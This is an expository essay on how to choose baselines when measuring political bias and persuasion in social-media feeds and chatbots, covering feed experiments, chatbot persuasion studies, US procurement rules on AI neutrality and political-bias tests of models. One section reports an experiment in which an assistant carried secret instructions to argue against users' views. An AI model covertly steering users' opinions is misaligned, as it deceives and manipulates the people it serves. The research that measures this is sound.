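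### What the feed experiments compared

Huszár and colleagues (2021) used a chronological baseline in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, the largest experiment on political amplification. They compared personalised feeds with the reverse-chronological feeds that Twitter had kept for a randomly chosen control group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts. The algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied.

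That result shows a difference between two feeds, but not that the right got more attention than it should have. If right-wing politicians posted less often than left-wing ones but attracted more interest per post, a chronological feed would give them little space, and almost any feed based on interest would amplify them. A baseline of equal attention per politician, or attention in proportion to votes, could have given a different answer. The control group also doesn't show what Twitter would have been like if nobody had used the algorithm, because its members still saw posts by people who did.

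*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used a different baseline. During the 2024 US presidential election, the researchers set up artificial accounts on X (formerly Twitter) and compared the feeds of partisan accounts with those of politically balanced ones. Elon Musk, who owns X, was among the users most "de-amplified" for left-leaning accounts, meaning that they saw him less than balanced accounts did. This comparison is a good test of whether X treats left and right differently, but it wouldn't detect X promoting Musk to everyone, because the balanced accounts used the algorithm too.

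Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with two baselines, one of which was chronological order. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that each of 806 users would have seen when ranked by predicted engagement and the first ten in chronological order, and asked the users about every tweet. They report differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary. Tweets in the engagement feed were angrier (by 0.47 SD) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD), and they made readers feel worse about their opponents (0.17 SD). Users liked the engagement feed's tweets slightly more overall, but liked its political tweets less.

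The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets by choosing the ten that each user said they most wanted to see, which is a rough version of the reflective baseline. The engagement feed was still angrier and more partisan than this one. It made readers feel worse about their opponents than the chronological feed did, but its effect on those feelings did not differ significantly from the third feed's. The third feed was calmer mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. It contained about as many attacks on the other side as the engagement feed did.

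Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of them selected by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with a larger pool might do better. They also found that breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without hiding the other side. But this tie-break relies on a judgement that hostility is bad, in addition to the user's own judgement.

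### Switching a feed off and switching it on

The studies of Twitter's rankings mostly measured what people saw. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested whether the order of a feed also changes what people think. Around the 2020 US election, they moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds and left a control group on the default algorithms. The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

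The control condition, Facebook's algorithmic feed, changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, some to reduce the spread of untrustworthy news. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed had a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content than the chronological one. From separate data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in the period of the changes.

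If the emergency changes caused all of that fall and applied throughout the experiment, Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have reduced untrustworthy content by only about 22% compared with a chronological feed. The true figure is probably between that and the experiment's reported figure, since the changes began partway through and the two teams measured untrustworthiness differently. A researcher who uses "the current algorithm" as a baseline therefore needs a record of every change to it.

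The correction matters more for claims about exposure than for claims about opinion. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports another experiment from the same election, in which researchers cut the content users saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70% and found no measurable effect on the many outcomes they had chosen in advance.

Guess and colleagues had tested only what happens when people who already use an algorithmic feed stop using it. In an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested both stopping and starting. They randomly assigned people to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About a quarter of them had used the chronological feed before the experiment.

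| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points, not significant |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point, not significant |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points, not significant |

Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events, while switching it off moved them by a negligible 0.02. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

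Part of the explanation seems to be whom people follow. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it. The algorithm has therefore partly shaped a long-time user's chronological feed, and comparing that feed with the algorithmic one misses any effect the algorithm has had on both.

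This could also explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiment found no effect on attitudes, though the evidence is not conclusive. X and Meta's platforms differ, and people who choose a chronological feed may react differently from those who accept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but couldn't adjust for personality. Still, an experiment that only switched an algorithm off doesn't prove that the algorithm never had an effect.

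Comparing a platform with no platform captures the influence of followed accounts, friends and everything else on the site. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who left Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. In another, leaving during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. These experiments measure more of a platform's influence, but they can't show whether a regulator should change the ranking, the advertising or something else. The results also depend on what people did with the free time, since someone who swaps Facebook for cable news may be no less exposed to politics.

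### Persuasion by chatbots

A chatbot has no chronological version to compare it with. Most researchers pay people to have a political conversation with a chatbot, then measure how much their opinions have changed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people rated their attitude to an assigned issue, received arguments from a language model, and rated their attitude again immediately afterwards. The researchers varied the model, the persuasive strategy and whether the model used personal data. This is a good way to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive, but everyone in the experiments received the arguments, and in ordinary life many users never raise the issue.

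Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this matters. They built a general-purpose assistant and paid people to use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the assistant without those instructions. At the end, one of these two groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

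| | Secret persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Ordinary assistant | Ordinary assistant and a chat about autumn |
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (95% interval 16.9 to 24.9) |

The secret instructions had little effect largely because the assistant had few chances to follow them. After five weeks, only a third of that group had had a conversation mentioning basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60%. Even if the whole effect fell on those 60%, it would average less than 0.06 SD among them. The mentions were also brief, because the assistant had instructions to bring up the subject only in passing.

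The same kind of instruction worked better when people had a reason to discuss the subject. In a separate test during the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media. An assistant told to present social media favourably moved opinion by 0.17 SD compared with one told to give both sides, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. A company's ability to persuade in secret may therefore depend on whether it can steer people towards the subject, for example through suggested questions on the home page. Velez and colleagues gave every group the same suggestions, so their main comparison can't measure the effect of the suggestions.

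It also cannot measure the influence of the ordinary assistant, because the control groups used that assistant too. If an ordinary assistant made all its users five points more favourable to basic income, everyone in the experiment would have moved by five points, and the difference between the groups would still have been about one point.

### Testing whether a deployed assistant shifts opinion

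A regulator should choose the comparison according to what the rule is meant to prevent.

| What the regulator wants to know | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Whether a secret change made the assistant more persuasive | The changed assistant against the same assistant without the change |
| How persuasive the assistant could be if someone misused it | A conversation meant to persuade against an unrelated conversation |
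| Whether it persuades better than existing methods | The assistant against advertisements or human persuaders |
| Whether ordinary use shifts opinion | People with access to the assistant against similar people without it |

Comparisons with existing methods are useful for rules about political campaigns. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. If a campaign replaced its canvassers with chatbots, the canvassers would be the right baseline. But someone who asks a chatbot for help with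 a tax form wouldn't otherwise have talked to a debater or a canvasser, so we can infer little about ordinary use from these results.

Finding out whether a deployed assistant shifts opinion requires comparing people who have access to it with people who don't. Tests of a model's own political lean measure only its answers, which may not affect anyone. The control group should be free to use whatever it normally would, such as a search engine. If that includes a rival chatbot, the experiment compares the effects of two products, so a regulator concerned about chatbots in general would need a control group that used none.

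The experiments on X are a reason to recruit people who don't yet use an assistant and give a random half of them access. Paying existing users to stop could miss lasting effects, just as switching off X's algorithm did. But people who still don't use an assistant may be unusual, so the regulator would have to be careful about applying the results to everyone else.

Such an experiment would also have to be large. Velez and colleagues' final survey had 2,566 respondents, and the uncertainty in their one-point estimate was bigger than the estimate. With a similar design, a regulator would need roughly 37,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of one point. Changes in opposite directions could also cancel out in the average. Velez and colleagues knew which way the assistant was arguing with each person, but a regulator testing an ordinary assistant wouldn't. If the assistant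 moved half its users five points to the left and the other half five points to the right, the average change would be zero. The regulator should therefore specify the issues beforehand, and check whether opinions have spread out or converged as well as whether the average has moved.

Even a well-measured shift in opinion isn't necessarily a fault, since people who learn something may change their minds. A regulator who wants to separate learning from undue influence could give a third group a balanced briefing on the same issues. If the assistant's users became five points more favourable to a carbon tax and the briefing's readers became four points more favourable, information alone might account for most of the shift. Someone would still have to write the briefing, and opponents of the tax might object to what it left out.

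## Writing a demand for political neutrality

A government agency that buys a chatbot will usually write a demand for neutrality into the contract and check the chatbot's answers, rather than recruit 37,000 people to find out whether it shifts opinion. The contract's wording then sets the baseline, often without anyone having discussed it.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), in July 2025. It tells US agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Since December 2025, agencies have had to include demands for political neutrality whenever they invite bids for a language model or order one. The order covers government purchases, unlike Executive Order 14365, which concerns state laws.

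### Two principles, several baselines

Truth-seeking requires a model to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". The baseline for this requirement is the evidence, so a model meets it even if a truthful answer helps one party.

Ideological neutrality is harder to define. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless users ask for them or can readily find out about them.

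The ban on encoding judgements concerns neutrality of aim. Suppose one developer secretly instructs a model to favour a party, while another unknowingly trains a model on text that favours the same party. The two models could give identical answers, but only the first developer has broken the ban.

An official could read the demand for neutral tools as a rule about effects, which both models would fail. But "manipulate" usually implies intent, so a contractor could reply that this demand is about aims too. If it is about effects, the order doesn't specify whether the answers must favour no side or whether no side may gain supporters. It also doesn't specify a baseline for comparison.

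The exception for judgements that users can find out about introduces another baseline, which is what the user knows. A developer could build a model that favours one party and still comply with the ban by publishing the instructions that make it do so, but few people would call that model nonpartisan.

The order gives three examples of failures in earlier models, and each relies on a different baseline. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers, and the baseline is the historical record. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races, and the baseline is equal treatment of matching requests. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. No record could show this answer is false. It presumably looks biased because most people would reject it, so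 the baseline is something like public opinion.

The two principles can also conflict. The order's opening section counts incorporating concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI. If an employee asks whether employers discriminate by race, a truthful answer would describe the audit studies that measure this, and an official could object that it contains DEI. The developer could reply that a well-supported finding isn't a dogma. That seems the better reading, but the order doesn't establish which principle prevails.

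### From the order to the contract

The White House budget office had to turn the order into instructions. Its director, Vought (2025), did so in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo repeats both principles but leaves out "such as DEI", which makes the wording even-handed on its face. It mostly requires paperwork. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies that want more can ask for the model's standing instructions or the results of bias tests. They can also ask whether a developer changed the model to comply with any regulation from outside the federal government, which would include a state law against discrimination.

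Vought's memo gives one example of a bias test, which compares a model's answers to paired prompts on political topics. This suggests a baseline of equal treatment, but the memo doesn't require the test or specify how similar the answers must be. An agency could therefore collect every document on the list and still have no way to decide whether a model was neutral. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

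The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies buy through, had to write a clause that a contractor could breach. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the agency published a draft in March 2026 and a revision in June. The final clause took effect on 19 October.

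| Text | What it demands | How strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Truthful, neutral models with no hidden, intentional judgements | Models "shall be" neutral, but guidance must allow for technical limits |
| Budget office memo, December 2025 | The same, without naming DEI | Vendors supply documents, and agencies may ask for test results |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Truthful, neutral systems with no intentional judgements; names DEI | "Commercial efforts" |
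| GSA draft, June 2026 | The same, without naming DEI | Contractors "must ensure" it |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Pentagon guidance, October 2026 | The executive order's two principles | Compulsory, in wording that officials can adapt |

Small changes in these texts matter. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), banned intentional partisan judgements but omitted the exception for those a user asks for. Read literally, it would have stopped a developer from training a model to write a one-sided speech for an official who wanted one. The June draft extended the ban to judgements introduced through the choice of training data. Since every developer has to choose training data, a contractor would have had to show why it chose its data.

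GSA dropped most of this in the October clause. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the ban on partisan judgements is gone, along with most of the language on "unbiased AI principles". But the government may still test models for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says a formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again.

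Softening "must ensure" to "reasonable efforts" changes how hard a contractor has to try, but not what it has to achieve. That works for accuracy, because people can usually agree on what counts as an error. They don't agree in the same way on what counts as "neutral", so GSA was probably right to remove the word. The tests now raise the same problem. If a model fails a government test for ideological content, the agency can stop using it, so whoever writes the test chooses the baseline. In the March draft, GSA reserved the right to keep its tests secret. Developers could train models to pass if they knew the questions, so GSA has a good reason to hide those, but that reason doesn't extend to the standard for passing, and I see no other good reason to hide it.

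The word "unsolicited" points to what the user asked for as the baseline. A chatbot's plea for a carbon tax is unsolicited if an employee requested a summary of emissions data, but not if the employee requested the case for a carbon tax. The word "ideological" is more troublesome, and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, whom Will (2026) interviewed in *‘Hallelujah’*, worries that officials could use it to reject any content they dislike.

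The Pentagon kept the older wording. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that its memo of 20 October requires compliance with the order and supplies templates for requests and contracts, which officials can tailor to the risk of each purchase. A company that sells the same model through GSA and to the Pentagon may therefore owe reasonable efforts at accuracy under the GSA contract and ideological neutrality under the Pentagon contract.

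### What contractors objected to

The most detailed objections are in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), which the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wrote on behalf of companies that sell to the government. The comments make three main complaints about the June draft.

One objection is that no language model can always be truthful, because all of them sometimes make things up. This is a sound objection to an absolute duty to be truthful, but not to a duty to make "reasonable efforts."

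Another objection is that "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" are subjective, so two contracting officers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The companies asked for testable criteria or an established evaluation method. GSA removed the words without supplying the criteria.

The companies also argue that many contractors build on somebody else's model and can't change how its developer trained it. This is only partly convincing, because a contractor can test several models before choosing one, and it writes its own instructions to the model it chooses. The June draft let contractors rely on a signed statement from the developer, but the companies replied that large developers don't sign such statements for individual customers. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, went further and asked GSA to withdraw the rule, according to *Revised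 GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

Others worried about how officials would use the principles. EPIC (2026) and three other advocacy groups called them "ill-defined" and asked GSA to remove them. The law firm Baker Botts, in *GSA's New AI Clause*, noted that state laws increasingly require companies to test their systems for demographic bias, and that an official might treat this testing as prohibited ideology.

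Supporters of the rules answer that the government is only acting as a customer. The order states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" private AI models but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. It also told the budget office to allow for technical limits and give vendors latitude. The Department of Energy (2026), in its instructions to its buyers, adds that neutral systems maintain public trust. Trump was blunter, saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

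The argument about trust is the strongest of these, because a public agency serves people who voted for every party. But it supports a standard that people on all sides would recognise as fair, and an order that names only one side's ideas as dogma makes such a standard harder to achieve. It also doesn't address the complaint about vagueness. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, told Will that GSA's changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

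### Which arguments show that neutrality is impossible

Contractors mostly complained that they couldn't be sure of complying. Fisher and colleagues make the stronger claim that nobody could comply. They give several reasons, some much more convincing than others.

Fisher and colleagues argue that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility. This means no system can be neutral between all values, including intolerance, but a system can still treat two parties alike, just as a referee committed to the rules can treat two teams alike. Fisher and colleagues accept something close to this when they allow that people who accept the values behind neutrality may be able to justify political principles neutrally.

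They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is also a position. A chatbot therefore can't become neutral by agreeing with the centre. But it can describe several positions without adopting any, although somebody has to decide which ones to include.

Their claim that silence favours the stronger side holds only against some baselines. Their point that intentions and consequences are unknowable shows that neutrality is hard to prove, not that it is impossible.

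The technical reasons mostly show that neutrality is difficult rather than impossible. Training data contain political bias, and so do the judgements of the people who rate a model's answers during training. That makes a biased model likely, but developers can correct for a bias once they have specified and measured it. Fisher and colleagues themselves call the complete removal of bias an "unsolved research challenge".

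Randomness is a better argument, at least against absolute rules. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so a model that is neutral on average will sometimes give a slanted answer. If one in every 1,000 answers is slanted, an agency that asks 5,000 questions has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one. The model would almost certainly breach a rule that every answer must be neutral, but it would easily meet a rule that allows up to 1% of answers to be slanted.

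The most serious objection to demanding neutrality is that people disagree about what it means, so an answer that one person considers neutral will look biased to another. A model therefore can't be neutral in everyone's eyes, but a developer can still meet a single baseline that the contract specifies.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality cannot be achieved, so they propose eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to a single answer, some to a system's behaviour as a whole, and one to the entire market.

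| Level | Technique | What it involves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | Declining to respond | Users get no help, even with questions about their own rights |
| Answer | Avoidance | Offering related facts without answering | Users may be confused, or take a fact as an endorsement |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting every reasonable view | Long answers; weak claims can look as credible as strong ones; someone must decide what is reasonable |
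| Answer | Output transparency | Taking a side and labelling the bias | The answer can still persuade people |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and comparable topics alike | No personal tailoring; answers may be consistently biased |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own views | Users see less of the other side; personalisation takes computing power and memory |
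| System | System transparency | Publishing the system's overall biases | Users may be swayed even when they know |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Offering many systems with different known biases | Contradictory answers, and more room for unsafe systems |

Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and how much control it gives users. None does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user control.

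It is a stretch to say that all eight techniques approximate neutrality. A labelled answer that takes a side still favours that side, and Fisher and colleagues mark both forms of transparency as failing on fairness. A label protects the user's ability to make an informed choice, which is worthwhile but is a different aim from neutrality. The techniques can also contradict each other. A system can't give conservatives and liberals the same answer and also match the views of each, so a contract that demanded both uniform and reflective neutrality would be impossible to fulfil.

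Refusal is neutral only if the system refuses both sides. A diverse market of models does little for an agency whose staff all use one chatbot. Even for the public, Fisher and colleagues think a diverse market did not yet exist when they wrote, because most models leaned liberal.

Before choosing a technique, someone has to decide which questions are contested. Fisher and colleagues tested models from 2024 on 48 statements drawn from the UN's declaration of human rights, which they thought a model should simply answer. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers. These figures are rough, because a separate run of GPT-4o labelled the answers and a small human check found only 75% agreement. Still, a contract that requires balance on "political topics" would leave it up to the model whether to treat the right to a fair trial as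 political.

### One question, three drafts

Suppose an agency wants a chatbot to be neutral on whether human activity causes climate change. In an invented national survey, 60% of people think the cause is mainly human, 30% think it is mainly natural, and 10% think the climate isn't changing. The agency could write its demand in any of these ways:

- *Equal treatment.* If the system grants a request that favours one answer, it must grant the matching request for the opposite answer, with equal effort and the same tone.
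- *Proportion to public opinion.* When the system describes views on the question, each view's share of the text must be within five percentage points of its share in the latest national survey.
- *Fidelity to evidence.* Whenever the system discusses the question, it must state which answer published research best supports, and how strongly.

The table shows which responses each draft would permit. For the first four, we assume the chatbot responds the same way to someone who asks whether the cause is natural.

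| Response | Equal treatment | Public opinion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the cause is mainly human, and describes no other view | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Gives human and natural causes half the space each, with no conclusion | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Divides the space 60/30/10, with no conclusion | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Divides the space 60/30/10, then reports that research strongly supports a human cause | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
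| Writes a persuasive essay for a human cause, with the research finding, but refuses to write one for a natural cause | Forbidden | Not covered | Allowed |

Equal treatment permits a wide range of answers, including false ones, because it compares responses only with each other. A chatbot that told everyone the climate wasn't changing would pass. The draft also has to specify what "equal" covers. If it required the chatbot to agree equally often with opposite claims, an honest chatbot would fail, because it would have to agree that climate change is mainly natural as often as it agreed that it is mainly caused by humans.

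The public-opinion draft makes the correct answer depend on the survey. If belief in a human cause fell by 15 points, the chatbot would have to change its answer even though the science hadn't changed. The agency would also have to decide whose opinion counts, and a chatbot for the whole country would give different answers from one for a single state.

One response satisfies all three drafts because the opinion draft governs how much space each view gets, while the evidence draft governs the conclusion. These two drafts would conflict if both governed space. If the evidence draft required 95% of the text to describe a human cause, with the same five-point tolerance, the requirements would be 35 points apart and the tolerances would add up to only ten, so no answer could meet both.

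The evidence draft is less useful when the question is whether the government should tax carbon emissions. Researchers can estimate how far a tax would cut emissions and who would pay, but not how much today's fuel bills should count against future harm. Equal treatment is more useful here because the chatbot would help equally with speeches for and against the tax, without having to claim in either that research had settled the matter.

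An agency could therefore require a chatbot to follow the evidence on factual claims and treat requests to argue a case equally, and use surveys only when somebody asks what the public thinks. Most of this is already in the federal texts. Truth-seeking is close to the evidence draft, and Vought's pairs of prompts could test equal treatment. The agency would still need a rule for questions that mix facts and values, such as whether a carbon tax would "hurt" the economy. It could require the chatbot to give the estimated effect on incomes and prices, then explain why people disagree about whether the tax is worth that effect.

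## Testing a model for political neutrality

The federal rules on neutral models don't specify which test to run. Whoever designs the test must decide which questions to ask, what else to put in the prompt, who scores the answers, and which answer counts as leaning neither way. That zero point is the test's baseline, but the other choices can change the result just as much. In one 2026 test, for example, 80% of an OpenAI model's political answers gave only left-leaning arguments. A second tester started from the same questions, changed the instructions, dropped some of the questions and got 16%.

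### The Washington Post's test

Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested six models for the Washington Post in June 2026. Researchers at Dartmouth College and Stanford University wrote the 30 questions to resemble things people might ask a chatbot, on topics such as the electoral college, single-payer health care and the death penalty. The Post instructed each model to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level, and not to give "the essay" a title. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both, with both as the neutral baseline.

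GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the share of left-only answers was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for xAI's Grok 4.3 and 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 50% for Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles.

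The Post asked each question five times and got fairly stable results, so chance probably wasn't their main cause. But it used one set of instructions, and others might have produced different results. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use its products.

### From 80% to 16%

A detailed replication followed, apparently by John-Clark Levin, because it repeats, in places almost word for word, an argument in Levin's *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"* (The American Mind, 2023). Levin first used the Post's instructions and got similar results, then removed the instructions in stages.

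| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the Post's instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, and fewer questions | 15.8% | 0% |

In the last condition, GPT-5.5 gave both sides in 81.1% of its answers and Claude in all of them.

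The word limit has an effect because 30 words leave little room for a second argument. Removing the other instructions had an even larger effect on GPT-5.5, though they look harmless. When Levin tested them one at a time, the ban on titles seemed to matter more than the reading level, perhaps because the word "essay" invites a model to argue for one side. The differences were within the margin of error, so this is only a guess. A forced choice can have a similar effect. In the 2023 essay, Levin found that ChatGPT presented both sides of most disputes when asked an open question, but sometimes favoured Democratic positions when it had to pick one. It also agreed, within seconds, that women should have a right to abortion and that fetuses should have a right to life.

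For the last row, Levin kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the answer that the Post treated as left-leaning and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the one it treated as right-leaning. One of the Post's questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The Post counted an answer that argued only against conquest as left-leaning, although most Republicans would presumably oppose conquest too.

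The percentages imply that Levin collected 150 answers from each model and had 95 left after dropping 11 of the 30 questions. If so, the dropped questions accounted for 36 of GPT-5.5's 51 left-only answers and all 14 of Claude's. Most of the remaining imbalance therefore came from questions where few members of one party supported the answer attributed to it.

Dropping those questions makes sense in a test of whether a model takes sides between the parties. But Levin's rule also leaves out a view held by 29% of Republicans and includes one held by 31%, so the list of questions will change as opinion does. The table also can't show how much each choice matters by itself, because Levin made the changes in only one order. If Levin had dropped the 11 questions but kept the Post's instructions, GPT-5.5's figure might have fallen by more than 18 points or by less.

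The right test conditions depend on how the model will be used. Most people who type a question into a chatbot don't limit the answer to 30 words, so Levin's version is closer to ordinary use. The Post's version might better match a product that reads out short answers. An agency should test a model with the instructions and length limits its staff will have.

### Mentioning both sides

The most obvious weakness of the Post's scoring still affects every row of that table. A critic pointed out that a model could mention both sides in every answer and still choose the left-wing policy whenever a user asked it to pick one, which few people would call neutral.

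Levin therefore had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the answers again by stricter criteria.

| Scoring of the same 95 answers | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only left-leaning arguments | 15.8% | 0% |
| Shows at least some preference for the left | 72.6% | 29.5% |
| Leans left overall, judged by evidence, framing and conclusions | 67.4% | 15.8% |

Changing only the scoring moved GPT-5.5's result by 57 points. Most of its lean was mild, and the judges rated only 10.5% of its answers solidly left-wing. They rated 81.1% of Claude's answers even-handed. Each judge came from the same company as one of the models it judged, but Levin compared the judges' scores and checked samples by hand.

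A test that rewards balance can also reward excessive balance. Gemini did best on the Post's measure, and it was the only model to offer an argument for military conquest. The Decoder objects that some of the right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model would have to misrepresent the facts to look balanced. The wording of a question can also make a model look biased when it isn't. The Post asked whether the government should decide what classes colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail", which suggests that conservatives oppose academic freedom. A model could defend academic freedom without siding with the left and still have its answer marked as left-leaning.

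The researchers who wrote the questions had instead asked 10,000 Americans to compare answers in pairs, and these raters saw nearly all the leading models as left-leaning. Stanford Graduate School of Business gives the example of an answer that called abolishing the death penalty fair and humane without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Harrison (2025) reports that a small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral. Public ratings are a good way to find out whether people will trust a chatbot, but they are a weaker test of accuracy, because a true answer may look slanted to people who are wrong about the facts.

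### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The wording of the five ranges from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral prompt is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one contains the claim that the country "is being invaded".

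Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several deserve attention
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. It says its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Charged liberal prompts had the largest effect on the answers.

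OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate the standard it wanted its models to meet, and even these don't score zero. Either OpenAI's best examples contain some bias or the judge marks down harmless features of an answer. In both cases, comparing a model's score with that of the reference answers is more informative than comparing it with zero.

The company also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because people rarely ask about politics. If one answer in 100 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

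A month after OpenAI published its test, Anthropic published one based on a different comparison. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair might request persuasive essays on opposite sides of a dispute. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model would score lower for writing three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The baseline is therefore the model's own answer to the opposite request. Anthropic also measured how often models acknowledged opposing views (46% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 31% for Meta's Llama 4) and how often they refused (5% and 9%).

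Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and Llama 4 scored 66%. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), Phan, Kim and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety later used Anthropic's pairs to test newer models.

| Developer | Anthropic's result, 2025 | Phan and colleagues' result, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 91% |
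| xAI | Grok 4, 96% | Grok 4.3, 53% |
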